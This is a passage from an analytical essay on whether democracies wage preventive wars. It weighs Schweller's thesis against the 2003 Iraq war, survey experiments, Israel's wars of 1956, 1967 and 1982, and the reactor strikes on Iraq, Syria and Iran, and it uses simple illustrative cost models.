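The Iraq war counts fully against Schweller only if the preventive motive was its main cause, and there are good reasons to doubt that this motive was the main cause of public support. Pew found that the two beliefs that best predicted support were that Saddam Hussein had helped the 11 September terrorists and that attacking Iraq would help the war on terrorism. Among supporters, 79 percent thought Saddam had played a part in the attacks. The belief that Iraq had nuclear weapons or was close to having them was a much weaker predictor, since 86 percent of supporters and 70 percent of opponents held it.

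This gives a defender of Schweller a strong argument. Many Americans seem to have thought they were fighting an enemy that had already attacked them. If so, voters accepted the war as retaliation rather than prevention, and the government needed their mistake to win support. Members of Congress also relied on terrorism to justify the war, since only 24 percent of its supporters in the House gave Iraq's weapons alone as a sufficient reason.

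This defence keeps Schweller's claim that voters dislike preventive war but gives up his prediction that democracies do not wage it. If a government can wage a preventive war by persuading voters that it is something else, their dislike does not prevent it. The defence also overstates how confused people were. Most of the senators who cited Iraq's weapons linked them to a future terrorist attack, and the fear that a rival will one day pass a bomb to terrorists is still a fear of what that rival will be able to do later.

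The government's own motives are harder to establish. Paul Wolfowitz, then deputy defence secretary, told an interviewer in 2003 that officials had settled on weapons of mass destruction as the public case for war because it was the one reason everybody could agree on. Others in and around the administration wanted to create a democracy in the Middle East, finish what the war of 1991 had left undone, or show resolve after 11 September. Levy is careful to say only that American leaders used popular fears of an Iraqi bomb as the main rationale for the wars of 1991 and 2003, and a public rationale need not be the cause.

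If American leaders had been sure that Iraq would never have such weapons, some of them might still have wanted to invade, but it is much harder to imagine Congress passing the resolution or Britain joining. The fear of future Iraqi weapons was therefore probably necessary for the war, but so was 11 September. Levy warns that in such cases the label "preventive war" hides the other causes. Iraq is still the best example outside Israel of a democracy fighting a preventive war. The preventive motive was not dominant for every official and citizen, but neither was it in 1914 or 1941.

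Iraq is easier to reconcile with the narrower version of the thesis. Schweller allowed in a note that democratic politics does not work against preventive war on weak opponents, and Iraq was very weak. Silverstone thinks this makes Iraq the fairer test, because in such an easy war only the moral objection stood in the way, and it failed to prevent the war. Schweller and Silverstone can both be right. The moral objection was not enough to stop an easy preventive war, and a democracy's reluctance to fight a difficult one may be no more than the caution any government would feel.

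### Experiments on striking a nuclear programme

Polls about Iraq cannot separate people's views of preventive war from their views of Saddam Hussein, Bush or 11 September. An experiment can avoid this problem by asking about a hypothetical country. In *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (2013), Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks surveyed national samples in Britain and the United States about such a country. They told respondents that it was developing nuclear weapons and would have its first bomb within six months, and asked whether they would support a military strike on its nuclear sites.

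Tomz and Weeks randomly told some respondents that the country was a democracy and others that it was not, so any difference in support must come from the description and not from differences between the respondents. They also varied whether the country was an ally and how strong its conventional forces were. Otherwise, respondents might have assumed that a democracy was friendly, and the experiment would have measured the effect of friendship instead.

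Tomz and Weeks found that support for a strike was more than ten percentage points lower in both countries when the target was a democracy. Respondents saw a democracy with nuclear weapons as less of a threat and thought attacking one was more immoral, but they did not expect the strike to be noticeably more costly or more likely to fail.

The result fits the part of Schweller's model in which a declining democracy accommodates a rising one, but it fits his moral argument less well. The assumption about the future was the same for every respondent, yet moral objections still varied with the target country's type of government. People seem to object more to attacking a certain kind of state than to attacking early.

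The experiment cannot show how much support a government loses by attacking early, because every respondent read about a preventive strike and none read about retaliation or an enemy about to invade. The scenario also removed the doubt that surrounds real programmes by telling respondents that the bomb was six months away. And the strike they judged, on a few sites, was much smaller than a war with 1,000 battle deaths.

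A ten-point drop in support when the target is a democracy would matter in a close vote. But it would not restrain a government considering war with an autocracy, and the rising states that worry democracies are usually autocracies.

### Counting power shifts and attacks

Surveys record what citizens say they would accept, but learning what governments do requires counting cases. In *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War* (2003), Douglas Lemke looked for the motive statistically, by testing whether shifts in power between states go together with war. Levy raises the serious objection that studies of this kind measure power with a single index, usually the one from the Correlates of War Project, which combines military, economic and population figures. That index changes slowly, as a country gains factories and soldiers over decades.

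Governments that turned to preventive war often feared more sudden shifts in power. Levy's examples include the completion of Russia's trans-Siberian railway, which alarmed Japan in 1904, the Czech arms sale to Egypt in 1955 and the Iraqi nuclear programme. The index does not measure any of these. A country's score can stay the same from one year to the next even if it is a year from having a nuclear bomb. A single number also does not distinguish between kinds of power. In the 1930s France worried about the size of the German army and Britain about German bombers. If a study finds no link between the index and war, the preventive motive may be rare, or the index may have missed the shifts that frightened governments.

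Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, avoid much of this difficulty by studying one kind of shift, a state getting close to having a nuclear weapon. They collected every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. An attack, or serious thought of one, was more likely if the two states had already had a violent conflict, if the state building the weapons had a highly autocratic government, or if the two states' foreign policy interests differed sharply.

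They also report in the 2009 working paper that the prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation did not deter states from attacking nuclear programmes. States that expected a rival to use its weapons, or to become more aggressive under their protection, accepted substantial consequences to stop the programme. If this also holds for democratic attackers, it counts against the view that only the expected consequences restrain democracies.

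The autocracy result concerns the target state's regime. An article on Good Authority, a political science website, explains that because autocrats answer to no legislature, court or voter, other governments expect them to be reckless with nuclear weapons. It calls such worries overblown but common among policymakers, and cites President Kennedy's fear of a nuclear-armed China as an example. Together with Tomz and Weeks's experiment, this suggests that the public and officials in a democracy share a bias that makes them more willing to attack an autocracy.

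The data have a drawback for testing whether democracies behave differently, because Fuhrmann and Kreps treat attacks and serious plans for attacks as one outcome. This suits their purpose, since real attacks are too few to analyse alone. But if democratic politics restrains leaders, it should do so between the plan and the attack. Eisenhower, who considered war in private but did not attack, would count the same as a dictator who considered it and attacked. A direct test of Schweller's idea would compare how often democracies and other states went ahead after seriously considering an attack.

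Fuhrmann and Kreps's data start in 1941 and include attacks made during wars that had already begun for other reasons, such as the Allied raids on Germany's nuclear research. The Belfer Center's *Preventing Proliferation Consequences and Alternatives to Using Military Force*, a set of slides on the same subject, likewise counts limited strikes, full-scale wars and operations within a war as preventive force. This definition is reasonable for studying how to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but an air raid in the third year of a war is not evidence either way about whether democracies start preventive wars.

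The small number of cases weakens the evidence on both sides of the argument. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one in five of the declining great powers that could have started a preventive war was a democracy, and that type of government made no difference. The chance that democracies started none of five preventive wars would then be 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. With ten wars it would be about 11 percent, and it would take fourteen for the chance to fall below 5 percent. These rough figures illustrate the problem that Walker's cases raised, which is that preventive wars between great powers are rare under any type of government.

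Silverstone makes the same point about the Cold War. No democracy has ever fought a preventive nuclear war, but neither has any dictatorship, so there is no difference for democracy to explain. This reasoning also limits what critics can claim. Adding Iraq to the list of preventive wars by democracies raises the count from zero to one. That disproves the claim that democracies never wage preventive war, but it leaves the rate at which they do so about as uncertain as before.

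### Leaders' beliefs

If type of government predicts so little, individual leaders' beliefs about nuclear weapons may predict more, as Rachel Whitlark (2021) argues in *All Options on the Table*. Some leaders take office convinced that the spread of nuclear weapons is dangerous everywhere, while others think that deterrence works and that new nuclear states settle down. Leaders also differ about whether they could deter a particular enemy. In her account, a leader who is pessimistic about both will consider force, and one who is relaxed about either is likely to look for alternatives. These beliefs form before the leader takes office, so they cannot simply be excuses for a decision already made.

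The strongest evidence for this view is that American leaders' attitudes to preventive war have varied without any change in the country's democracy. Truman called preventive war a weapon of dictators, but Eisenhower asked his advisers to think about it. American governments contained Iraq in the 1990s, and another invaded it in 2003. Officials disagreed even within Bush's cabinet. In November 2001 Colin Powell, the secretary of state, said that Iraq was fairly weak and "isn't going anywhere". Nine months later Vice President Cheney warned, "Time is not on our side."

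Powell and Cheney were looking at the same country with the same intelligence, so their beliefs must account for some of the difference between those two quotations. But Bush had been in office for eight months before 11 September without invading Iraq. The attack changed what the public would support and what officials feared, and a theory based on the beliefs a leader brings to office has to explain why those beliefs became decisive only then. Most likely, beliefs determine what a leader wants to do, but the leader can act on them only when events and politics allow it.

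Because Whitlark's cases come mainly from two democracies, the United States and Israel, they can show that leaders matter within a democracy but not that leaders matter more than the type of government. Schweller could reply that democracies choose and remove leaders in ways that weed out the most warlike. But American voters re-elected Bush in 2004, when it was already clear that Iraq had no stockpile of the weapons he had gone to war over.

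### The size and certainty of the power shift

In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) explain preventive war without relying on leaders' personalities or types of government. They observe that most large, rapid power shifts come from a state's decision to invest in weapons, whereas older theories treat shifts as something that happens to states, as when one economy grows faster than another. Their argument depends on whether the rival sees the investment coming.

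Suppose that a state's weapons programme would be visible from its first day. Its rival would attack before the weapons were ready, as long as the war would harm it less than the loss of power. Knowing this, the state does not start the programme, and there is no war. Now suppose the state could hide its programme. It may be tempted to build the weapons in secret and reveal them once they are finished. The rival knows this, and may attack without conclusive evidence, because by the time it had that evidence it would be too late.

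A much cruder calculation than their model illustrates the idea. Let *L* be what the rival would lose if the shift happened, *c* what it would lose in a war that would certainly stop the shift, and *p* its estimate of the chance that a secret programme exists. Attacking is worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *c*/*L*. If a government also suffers a political penalty *d* for starting a preventive war, the threshold rises to (*c* + *d*)/*L*.

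| Loss from the shift (*L*) | Cost of war (*c*) | Political penalty (*d*) | Attack pays if the chance of a secret programme is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 35% |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 60% |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0 | 5% |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 9% |

A powerful state that expects to lose little in a war and fears a large shift in power will attack on thin evidence. In the first row, it attacks when it puts the chance that its target has a programme at just over one in five. If that estimate is accurate, almost four out of five such attacks will hit a country with no programme. The 2003 invasion of Iraq looks very much like this, as do American officials' statements at the time. Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld argued that the United States could not wait for proof that Iraq was building a bomb.

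The political penalty again restrains a democracy less when the shift is larger. When the feared loss is 1, the penalty raises the threshold for attacking by fifteen points, so a democracy would let many suspicious cases pass that a dictatorship would attack. When the loss is 4, the penalty raises the threshold by only four points.

The political scientist David Lake disputed the application to Iraq in an exchange on The Duck of Minerva, a blog on international relations. He had argued that theories of rational bargaining only partly explain the Iraq war, because the two governments misread each other in ways that rational actors should have corrected. Debs and Monteiro answered that no useful theory explains every feature of a war, and that they had claimed only that the war could have happened without anyone being irrational. That modest claim is probably correct, but it leaves open whether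 American leaders based their estimate of *p* on evidence or on a prior conviction. If they relied on a prior conviction, Whitlark's explanation accounts for the estimate on which Debs and Monteiro's explanation depends.

The theory predicts that war becomes more likely as a state grows less certain that it would detect a rival's programme. Bombing can reduce that certainty, because the target scatters and hides what is left. After the American and Israeli attacks on Iran, an analysis in War on the Rocks observed that two military campaigns had made Iran's enriched uranium harder to find. A government that attacked because it was unsure what its rival was hiding may soon have the same reason to attack again.

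## Whether Israel's wars of 1956, 1967 and 1982 were preventive

On 29 October 1956 Israel dropped a battalion of paratroopers in the Sinai Desert, about 40 miles east of the Suez Canal. Britain and France joined the attack on Egypt two days later. This war is the earliest Israeli case against Schweller's claim. It was a much closer contest than the 2003 Iraq war, because Israel and Egypt were neighbours that had already fought a war in 1948.

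### The Czech arms deal

In September 1955 Egypt agreed to buy a large quantity of weapons from Czechoslovakia, a member of the Soviet bloc. Egypt's leader, Gamal Abdel Nasser, wanted to keep his country independent of both sides in the Cold War and to play a central role in the Arab world. The Israeli historian Golani (2010) writes in *The Sinai War and Suez Crisis, 1956-7* that the deal greatly increased Israel's fear of an attack by Egypt, or by several Arab states together as in 1948.

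Israel also worried about the British withdrawal from the Suez Canal, which Britain had agreed to in 1954 and completed in June 1956. An Egyptian army that moved into Sinai would no longer have a British garrison behind it. Israeli leaders therefore expected Egypt to gain modern weapons and more freedom to use them at about the same time.

In *Democracy and Preventive War*, Levy and Gochal (2001) used the 1956 campaign to test whether a democracy would go to war out of fear that the balance of power was shifting against it. Levy later identified two circumstances that made this fear more pressing. Israeli leaders thought a "second round" of war with the Arab states was inevitable, and they had failed to get arms from France or the United States. A government that is sure war is coming and cannot get new weapons has little reason to wait.

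Levy argues that fear of Egypt's future strength was necessary for the war but not enough to cause it. The events of the following year are better evidence that this fear was not enough than that it was necessary.

### Thirteen months of waiting

Before the Czech arms deal became public, Israeli leaders had decided to seize the Straits of Tiran, the passage from the Gulf of Aqaba to the Red Sea, which Egypt had closed to Israeli ships. Israel was preparing the operation, which could have led to war, but Golani reports that the announcement of the deal stopped it. David Ben-Gurion, Israel's founding leader and defence minister at the time, told the government and the army that Israel would do nothing that might lead to war until it had a "counter arms deal".

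The deal's first effect was to postpone a war. If Israel had acted only on the preventive motive, it would have attacked quickly, before the Egyptians had learned to use their weapons. Ben-Gurion seems to have thought the odds were not good enough.

The army went on planning. *Israel's Road to the 1956 War* (Tal 1996) cites November 1955 orders for two operations, codenamed Omer and Shahar, and the minutes of a General Staff meeting on 26 December. The dates suggest that the generals wanted to strike while Egypt was still absorbing the weapons, and that Ben-Gurion would not yet let them.

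In 1956 Israel secured a weapons supplier and then allies against Egypt. Moshe Dayan, the chief of staff, and Shimon Peres, the director-general of the Defence Ministry, signed a secret agreement with France on 26 June. In return for weapons, Israel would provide intelligence for the French war against rebels in Algeria and, if needed, attack Egyptian targets. The first shipment arrived on 24 July. Two days later Nasser nationalised the company that ran the Suez Canal, and Britain and France began to plan an invasion.

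To create a pretext for intervention, Britain, France and Israel agreed at Sèvres, outside Paris, in October 1956 that Israel would land a small force near the canal. Britain and France would then order both sides to withdraw, and intervene when Egypt refused. In return, the French navy would protect Israel's coast, and French pilots would fly from Israeli bases because Israel could not yet use most of the jets it had bought. Israel did not have to invade the rest of Sinai until the British and French air forces were operating over Egypt.

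These terms greatly reduced what Israel could expect to lose. The offer from Britain and France was almost certainly another necessary condition, since Ben-Gurion had been unwilling to risk war without outside help. The offer also brings the 1956 war close to the exception Schweller left open for short wars with few losses.

But the French weapons also weaken the preventive explanation. Levy expects a declining state to be less tempted by war when it can get arms elsewhere, and by October 1956 Israel was getting them. Israel's leaders may have thought French help depended on the quarrel over the canal and would not last. That is also a reason to fight now rather than later, but it rests on the fear of losing an ally's help rather than on the enemy's growing strength.

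### What Egypt could do with the weapons

The historian Guy Laron challenges the usual account of what Israel feared in *Logic dictates that they may attack when they feel they can win* (2009). He uses Czechoslovak and Soviet reports to show that the Egyptian army had serious difficulty absorbing the new weapons. He also found assessments, written after the deal, in which Israeli military intelligence judged the Egyptian army no match for Israel's. Golani's account of the fighting likewise shows that only a small part of the arms had reached Egypt by October 1956, and that the Egyptian troops in Sinai had not yet put them into operation.

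Laron provides strong evidence against the idea that Israel attacked because it expected an Egyptian attack at any moment. His evidence is weaker against the preventive explanation, because an assessment that Egypt was no match for Israel in 1956 could have been an argument for going to war that year.

The evidence does matter for how large a shift Israel should have expected. In the worked example given earlier, the declining state's chance of winning fell from 0.7 today to 0.3 tomorrow, so war was worth 1.3 and peace at most 1.2. If the rival were slow to master its new weapons and the chance fell only to 0.5, the rival would have to offer 0.4 tomorrow. Peace would then be worth up to 1.4, and the state would have no reason to attack. If the chance fell to 0.4, war and the best possible peace would be worth the same.

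Judging whether Israel had a preventive motive in 1956 requires knowing what Israeli analysts predicted for 1957 or 1958, and whether Ben-Gurion believed them. Golani says that Ben-Gurion accepted the need for another war but thought it far riskier than Dayan did. The intelligence assessments were closer to Dayan's confidence than to Ben-Gurion's anxiety.

### Leaders who already wanted a war

Golani traces the 1956 war to a struggle inside Israel's ruling party, Mapai, that began before the arms deal. Moshe Sharett, who was prime minister while Ben-Gurion was temporarily retired, thought the Arab states would eventually have to accept Israel and that it should not start a war in the meantime. Dayan, who became chief of staff in December 1953, thought Israel had to start a second round of war. He tried to bring one about by answering attacks from Egypt and Jordan with heavier reprisals, but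 Sharett thwarted him.

Ben-Gurion returned as defence minister in February 1955 and as prime minister that November. Tal cites Ben-Gurion's diary entry for 6 April 1955 on a proposal to take over the Gaza Strip, which Egypt then controlled. The proposal came five months before Egypt's arms deal with Czechoslovakia, so those weapons cannot explain it.

Dayan's reasoning was still partly preventive. He thought Israel was gradually losing the deterrence it had won in 1948–49 and should therefore fight at once, preferably against Egypt, its strongest enemy. But the decline he saw was in Israel's reputation among its neighbours, and Levy's definition, which requires a shift in military power, does not easily cover that. Dayan also hoped that victory would produce a peace treaty with better borders and more water, which are gains rather than protection against decline. Quillette's *Reshaping the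 Middle East* (2026) says the planners had an even larger aim and expected that toppling Nasser would transform the region.

In *The domestic sources of Israel's decision to launch the 1956 Sinai campaign* (2015), Laron argues that the security threats did not dictate any particular response, since Israel could have adopted a defensive posture. In explaining why Israel chose war, he gives equal weight to a severe economic crisis caused by mass immigration between 1948 and 1951. Between 1953 and 1956 the crisis brought together what he calls a war coalition of Ben-Gurion, the Mapai party bosses and the army. They had different interests, but each saw a war against Israel's neighbours as a way to advance them.

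Laron is right that a government that fears a power shift still has choices, but his explanation is weaker on timing. A coalition that formed over three years can explain why Israel was ready to fight by 1956, but not why Israel held back in the autumn of 1955 and attacked a year later. The French arms and the Suez crisis explain the timing much better.

### Raids across the border

In public, Ben-Gurion's government gave a simpler reason for the 1956 attack, describing it as a broad reprisal for raids from Egypt. In January 1957 Ben-Gurion told the Knesset, Israel's parliament, that Arab rulers had waged a "mini-war" against Israel for eight years. Many historians have accepted a version of this explanation. Tal reports that Benny Morris, in *Israel's Border Wars*, treats the campaign as the direct continuation of the border clashes with Egypt. Menachem Begin, who was in opposition in 1956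 and later became prime minister, also said Israel went to war because it needed to destroy the fedayeen, the Palestinian fighters who raided Israel.

Tal explains that Israeli defence doctrine distinguished "day-to-day security", such as patrols and reprisals, from "basic security", which meant preparing for total war. According to the border explanation, day-to-day security problems grew into a basic security war. The Czech weapons were a basic security problem from the beginning.

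The Israeli government's statements are weak evidence that border raids led it to war in 1956. The landing near the canal was part of the plan made at Sèvres, and Israel's main objectives were the Straits of Tiran and northern Sinai, which it hoped to use in bargaining. Morris's case does not depend on these statements. The raids did make Israelis more willing to fight and gave the government a public justification in October 1956, but they do not explain why it needed French pilots and a British ultimatum to stop them.

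The raids may also have helped cause the arms deal. In late February 1955 Israel attacked an Egyptian headquarters in Gaza. *Why Did the Drums of War Beat?*, a lecture published by The Jerusalem Fund, an advocacy organisation, argues that this attack convinced Nasser to build up his army and so indirectly caused the 1956 war. If so, Israel went to war over a power shift it had helped to cause.

Historians dispute the claim that the Gaza raid caused Egypt's arms deal with the Soviet Union. Tal cites Rami Ginat, who argues that the two countries had concluded a deal before the raid. Tal also notes that Nasser did not mention Gaza in his January 1956 talks with an American envoy, Robert Anderson. Nasser did return to his concern about the Baghdad Pact, an anti-Soviet alliance that he saw as a threat to Egypt's influence. The raid's timing is therefore suggestive, but not good evidence that it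 caused the deal.

The explanations differ most in when they would expect Israel to move towards war.

| Explanation | When Israel should have moved towards war | Documents that bear on it | How the events fit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fear of Egypt's new weapons (Levy and Gochal) | After September 1955, before Egypt mastered the weapons | Plans Omer and Shahar, intelligence assessments | The army planned at once, but Israel waited thirteen months |
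| Border clashes (Morris) | When raids and reprisals were at their worst | Casualty records and daily intelligence reports | Israel called the attack a reprisal but planned it with Britain and France |
| Leaders seeking war (Golani) | Once Sharett was out of the way and Israel had weapons | Ben-Gurion's diary, General Staff minutes | Sharett lost his post in June 1956 and French weapons came in July |
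| Domestic war coalition (Laron) | From 1953 to 1956, as the coalition formed | Party and economic records | Fits the years but not the month |

Golani's explanation fits the dates best, and it casts doubt on the claim that the Czech deal was necessary for war. Without the deal, Israel would probably have seized the Straits of Tiran in the autumn of 1955 and might have been at war with Egypt a year earlier. Fear of Egypt's new weapons was at most necessary for the war Israel fought in 1956 alongside Britain and France.

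The preventive motive was still strong. Ben-Gurion had been more cautious than Dayan, and he most likely came to accept war because he feared Egypt's growing strength. So a democratic government did act partly on the reasoning that Schweller thought democracies reject. It is much less certain that this was the main cause, and unless it was, the 1956 war was not preventive in the sense that would disprove his claim outright.

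### Britain and France

Britain and France were also democracies, so if their motive was mainly preventive, 1956 would add two more cases against Schweller. Some of the British government's language suggests that it was. Prime Minister Anthony Eden had been foreign secretary during the Rhineland crisis and had built his reputation partly on opposing the Munich agreement of 1938. He was determined not to let another Hitler grow dangerously powerful.

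But Eden was reacting to Nasser's nationalisation of the canal company, which had already happened. The next day he announced that British troops would return to the canal. About 30 percent of the canal's traffic was going to or from Britain, and some British leaders thought the country's survival depended on oil from the Persian Gulf. Egypt was never going to match Britain's military power. Eden feared that Nasser could squeeze Britain's economy, which is a future threat, but not the military kind that Levy's definition requires.

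France had even less of a preventive motive. Its leaders had concluded that Nasser was the main supporter of the rebellion in Algeria, which had begun in November 1954. They wanted to cut off help to an enemy they were already fighting. Golani sees both decisions as reflecting an old imperial belief that a local leader who misbehaves should be removed from power.

The Anglo-French attack is therefore weak evidence against Schweller's claim. It is no evidence against the narrower form of that claim, because Egypt was not a rival of comparable strength to either country. It is better evidence against Kennan's argument that democracies cannot keep a planned attack secret. At Sèvres, three elected governments agreed on an attack that surprised the United States, the most important ally each of them had or hoped to have.

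### The war of June 1967

Israel attacked Egypt again on 5 June 1967, after Nasser had moved his army into Sinai and again closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Scholars, including Reiter, usually call Israel's attack preemptive. Quillette's essay contrasts the 1967 war, which Israel "did not seek and did not adequately plan for", with the war of 1956.

Begin, who had joined the Israeli cabinet just before the 1967 war, described it differently as prime minister in an August 1982 speech at the National Defense College. In the extracts printed by newspapers, *Excerpts from Begin Speech*, he says that the Egyptian troops in Sinai did not prove Nasser was about to attack. "We must be honest with ourselves," he says. "We decided to attack him."

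Begin's testimony is striking because he took part in the decision as a minister, but it does not settle the question. He was describing what the troop movements proved, not what the ministers believed at the time. He also had a reason to describe 1967 as a choice, because he was defending another war he had chosen. He still called the 1967 war one of self-defence "in the noblest sense of the term".

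If the ministers did not expect an immediate attack, they may have feared that Israel's position would get worse if they waited. An Israeli speech to the United Nations General Assembly, reproduced on Speakola, quotes an official Egyptian announcement that the noose around Israel's neck was "tightening gradually" and a 1963 Egyptian newspaper's prediction that Arab unity, not a declaration of war, would destroy Israel. Both describe a slow threat, like the ones that lead to preventive wars. But the speech was meant to make Israel's case, so it shows which dangers the government wanted other countries to see rather than which one made it attack.

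The timing of the 1967 war supports the view that it was preemptive. Egypt had been growing stronger since 1956, and Golani says that Soviet backing gave Nasser the weapons and confidence to provoke the war. If Israel had mainly wanted to stop that growth, it could have attacked in any of several earlier years. Instead, it attacked about three weeks after Egyptian troops began to enter Sinai in force.

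There was still a kind of power shift within those three weeks. Israel's army consists largely of reservists, whom the country cannot keep mobilised for long without crippling its economy. Egypt could keep its troops in Sinai at much less cost. Israel's leaders could therefore be unsure whether Egypt would attack and still conclude that they should fight sooner rather than later. This is close to preventive reasoning, but the danger came from an army already on the border. *A Surprise Out of Zion?* (Bass 2015), a RAND study of whether Israel warned Washington before its attacks, avoids the problem by grouping 1956, 1967 and the two reactor strikes as preemptive or preventive.

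Even if the 1967 war was partly preventive, it is weak evidence against Schweller's argument, because Israeli voters could see the danger for themselves and did not have to rely on a forecast.

### Lebanon and wars of choice

In June 1982 Israel invaded Lebanon to fight the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), which had been attacking Israel from there. Palestinian gunmen had shot the Israeli ambassador in London on 3 June. According to the Begin Center's *Peace for Galilee Operation*, Israel bombed targets in southern Lebanon, the PLO fired rockets at northern Israel, and the cabinet approved the invasion on 6 June. The stated aim, according to the news agency JTA's *Begin Optimistic That with the PLO's Departure the Military Stage*, was to push the PLO about 25 miles back from the border, out of rocket and artillery range, but the army went on to Beirut.

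The shooting in London was probably the occasion for the war rather than its cause. Alexander Haig, the American secretary of state at the time of the invasion, wrote in Time's *Alexander Haig* that Israel had wanted for more than a year to destroy the PLO in Lebanon. Ariel Sharon, then Israel's defence minister, later said that the army had drawn up plans years earlier to attack Beirut, according to JTA's *Sharon Breaks Silence on War in Lebanon*. Quillette's essay describes an ambition to install a new government in Lebanon and, as a result, to change at least one other government.

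Begin defended the Lebanon war in the same speech in which he discussed 1967. He divided Israel's wars into those it had fought because it had no alternative and those it had chosen. He put the war of 1948, the war of attrition that followed 1967, and the Yom Kippur War of 1973 in the first group, and the wars of 1956, 1967 and Lebanon in the second. The war of 1948 killed 6,000 of the country's 650,000 Jews, and the other two wars in the first group caused almost 10,000 casualties.

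Begin opened his speech with the Rhineland crisis of 1936, the same case that Schweller uses to show how democracies hold back. He said that a French attack on Germany then would have prevented the Second World War. This is the plainest argument for preventive war, and an elected prime minister was using it in public to justify a war, which is probably the best reason for calling the invasion of Lebanon preventive. Begin also claimed in the speech that no neighbouring country was now capable of attacking Israel. JTA's *Begin War in Lebanon Has Ensured Peace for the Foreseeable Future* reports that he told American donors the war had strengthened Israel's deterrence and secured peace for the foreseeable future.

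The analogy does not fit the rest of Begin's argument. He said that the PLO did not threaten Israel's existence but was killing its citizens, and asked whether Israel should have gone on counting the dead. This was a reason to stop attacks that were already happening, and he did not claim that the PLO was about to become too strong for Israel to defeat. *The Twelfth-Fourteenth Session of the Tenth Knesset* records him telling the Knesset in June 1983 that Lebanon had been a war of self-defence. He was not contradicting himself, since he had also called the 1967 war one of self-defence while describing it as a choice.

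A war of choice need not be preventive. Katz (2017), in *When Democracies Choose War*, uses "war of choice" for a war in which the state's survival is not at risk and its leaders could pursue their goals in other ways. His five cases include Israel's 1982 war in Lebanon and Britain's war that year to retake the Falkland Islands, which Argentina had already seized.

Schweller's thesis also covers only wars between states, and the PLO was not a state. Israeli forces fought Syrian troops in Lebanon, and a war to stop Syria's rise would have tested his claim. But in August 1982 Begin told a Knesset committee that Israel had no intention of attacking Syria.

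## Whether the attacks on Iraq, Syria and Iran count as preventive wars

In June 1981, a year before the invasion of Lebanon, Begin's government launched an attack with a much clearer motive. Eight Israeli F-16s, escorted by other fighters, flew across Jordan and Saudi Arabia and bombed Osirak, a reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad. They spent less than two minutes over the target. The bombs killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer, and every Israeli aircraft returned.

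Israel has since destroyed a reactor in Syria and attacked Iran in two much larger campaigns, the second together with the United States. It gave a similar reason each time, but the attacks range from a raid lasting minutes to a war that has killed thousands.

### Osirak and al-Kibar

In a public statement the day after the Osirak raid, the Israeli government claimed that the reactor would start up in July or September 1981, that Iraq could then make material for bombs as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and that Saddam Hussein would use them against Israel. It did not claim that Iraq had a bomb or was about to attack. It also argued that bombing a working reactor would spread radioactive fallout over Baghdad. Israel's deadline was therefore the reactor's start-up, and an Iraqi bomb was further off.

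Israel's raid on Iraq's reactor is close to a pure case of the preventive motive. The two countries share no border and had not fought since 1973, and the reactor's start date explains why Israel struck in June 1981. Defenders of the raid point out that Iraq had never ended the state of war it declared in 1948, so Israel was not starting a war. That may matter legally, but it does not explain the timing.

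Iraq, nine months into a war with Iran, did not retaliate. Instead, Saddam secretly put far more money and people into enriching uranium, at sites that inspectors found only after the 1991 Gulf War. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that Iraq would have struggled to make weapons material at Osirak, and that it pursued a bomb hesitantly until the raid made it determined to build one. Supporters of the raid reply that a working reactor would have given Saddam another route to a bomb by the time he invaded Kuwait in 1990. Both arguments are plausible, and Israel seems to have removed the danger from Osirak while making Iraq's later programme harder to detect.

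In 2007 Israel discovered that Syria was building a reactor with North Korean help at al-Kibar, in Syria's eastern desert. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President Bush to bomb it. Bush declined, partly because American intelligence agencies had found no plant for extracting plutonium from the reactor's fuel and so had little confidence that the reactor was part of a weapons programme. Israeli jets destroyed the reactor on the night of 5–6 September, when Israel believed it was close to starting up.

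Israel did not officially admit the attack until 2018. Its silence gave the Syrian president, Bashar al-Assad, a way to avoid retaliating. Syria denied that the building had been a reactor, cleared the site and did not hit back. In 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor.

There is no public evidence that Syria tried to build another reactor after Israel destroyed the one at al-Kibar. Al-Kibar is therefore a better argument for preventive strikes than Osirak, although Syria fell into civil war within four years and might otherwise have tried again.

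### Why a raid can pay when a war does not

The earlier example of secret programmes helps to explain why Israel chose raids. In that example, a rival's weapons would do the attacker 1 unit of harm and a full war would do it 0.6, so war was worthwhile only if the chance that the rival had a programme was above 60 percent.

The loss from a raid might be only 0.02, but the raid may fail, and the target may respond with the war the attacker hoped to avoid. Let *q* be the chance that the raid stops the programme and *r* the chance that the target responds with war. The raid is worthwhile if *p*, the chance that the programme exists, is above (0.02 + 0.6*r*)/*q*.

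| Option | Chance of stopping the programme (*q*) | Chance of war in response (*r*) | Expected cost | Pays if *p* is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full war | 1 | – | 0.60 | 60% |
| Raid on a target unlikely to respond | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 16% |
| Raid on a target that may respond | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Raid on a target very likely to respond | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 100% |

These numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. A raid with only an even chance of success is worth launching on much weaker evidence than a war would require if the target is unlikely to respond, but it is not worth launching if the target is very likely to respond, even when the attacker is certain that the programme exists. A raid probably also carries a smaller political penalty, because it is over before opponents at home can organise against it.

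Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 fit the second row. For many years Iran was closer to the last row, because it had long-range missiles and supported Hezbollah, a Lebanese armed group with a large stock of rockets aimed at Israel. Netanyahu planned an attack on Iran more than a decade before 2025 but did not carry it out.

In 2024 Israel badly weakened Hezbollah and damaged Iran's air defences. Iran could still respond, but Israel had good reason to expect a response to do less harm than it would have a few years earlier.

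### Whether the threshold saves Schweller's claim

Neither reactor raid caused anywhere near 1,000 battle deaths, so neither contradicts Schweller's claim as he worded it. The raids are much stronger evidence against his reasons for the claim.

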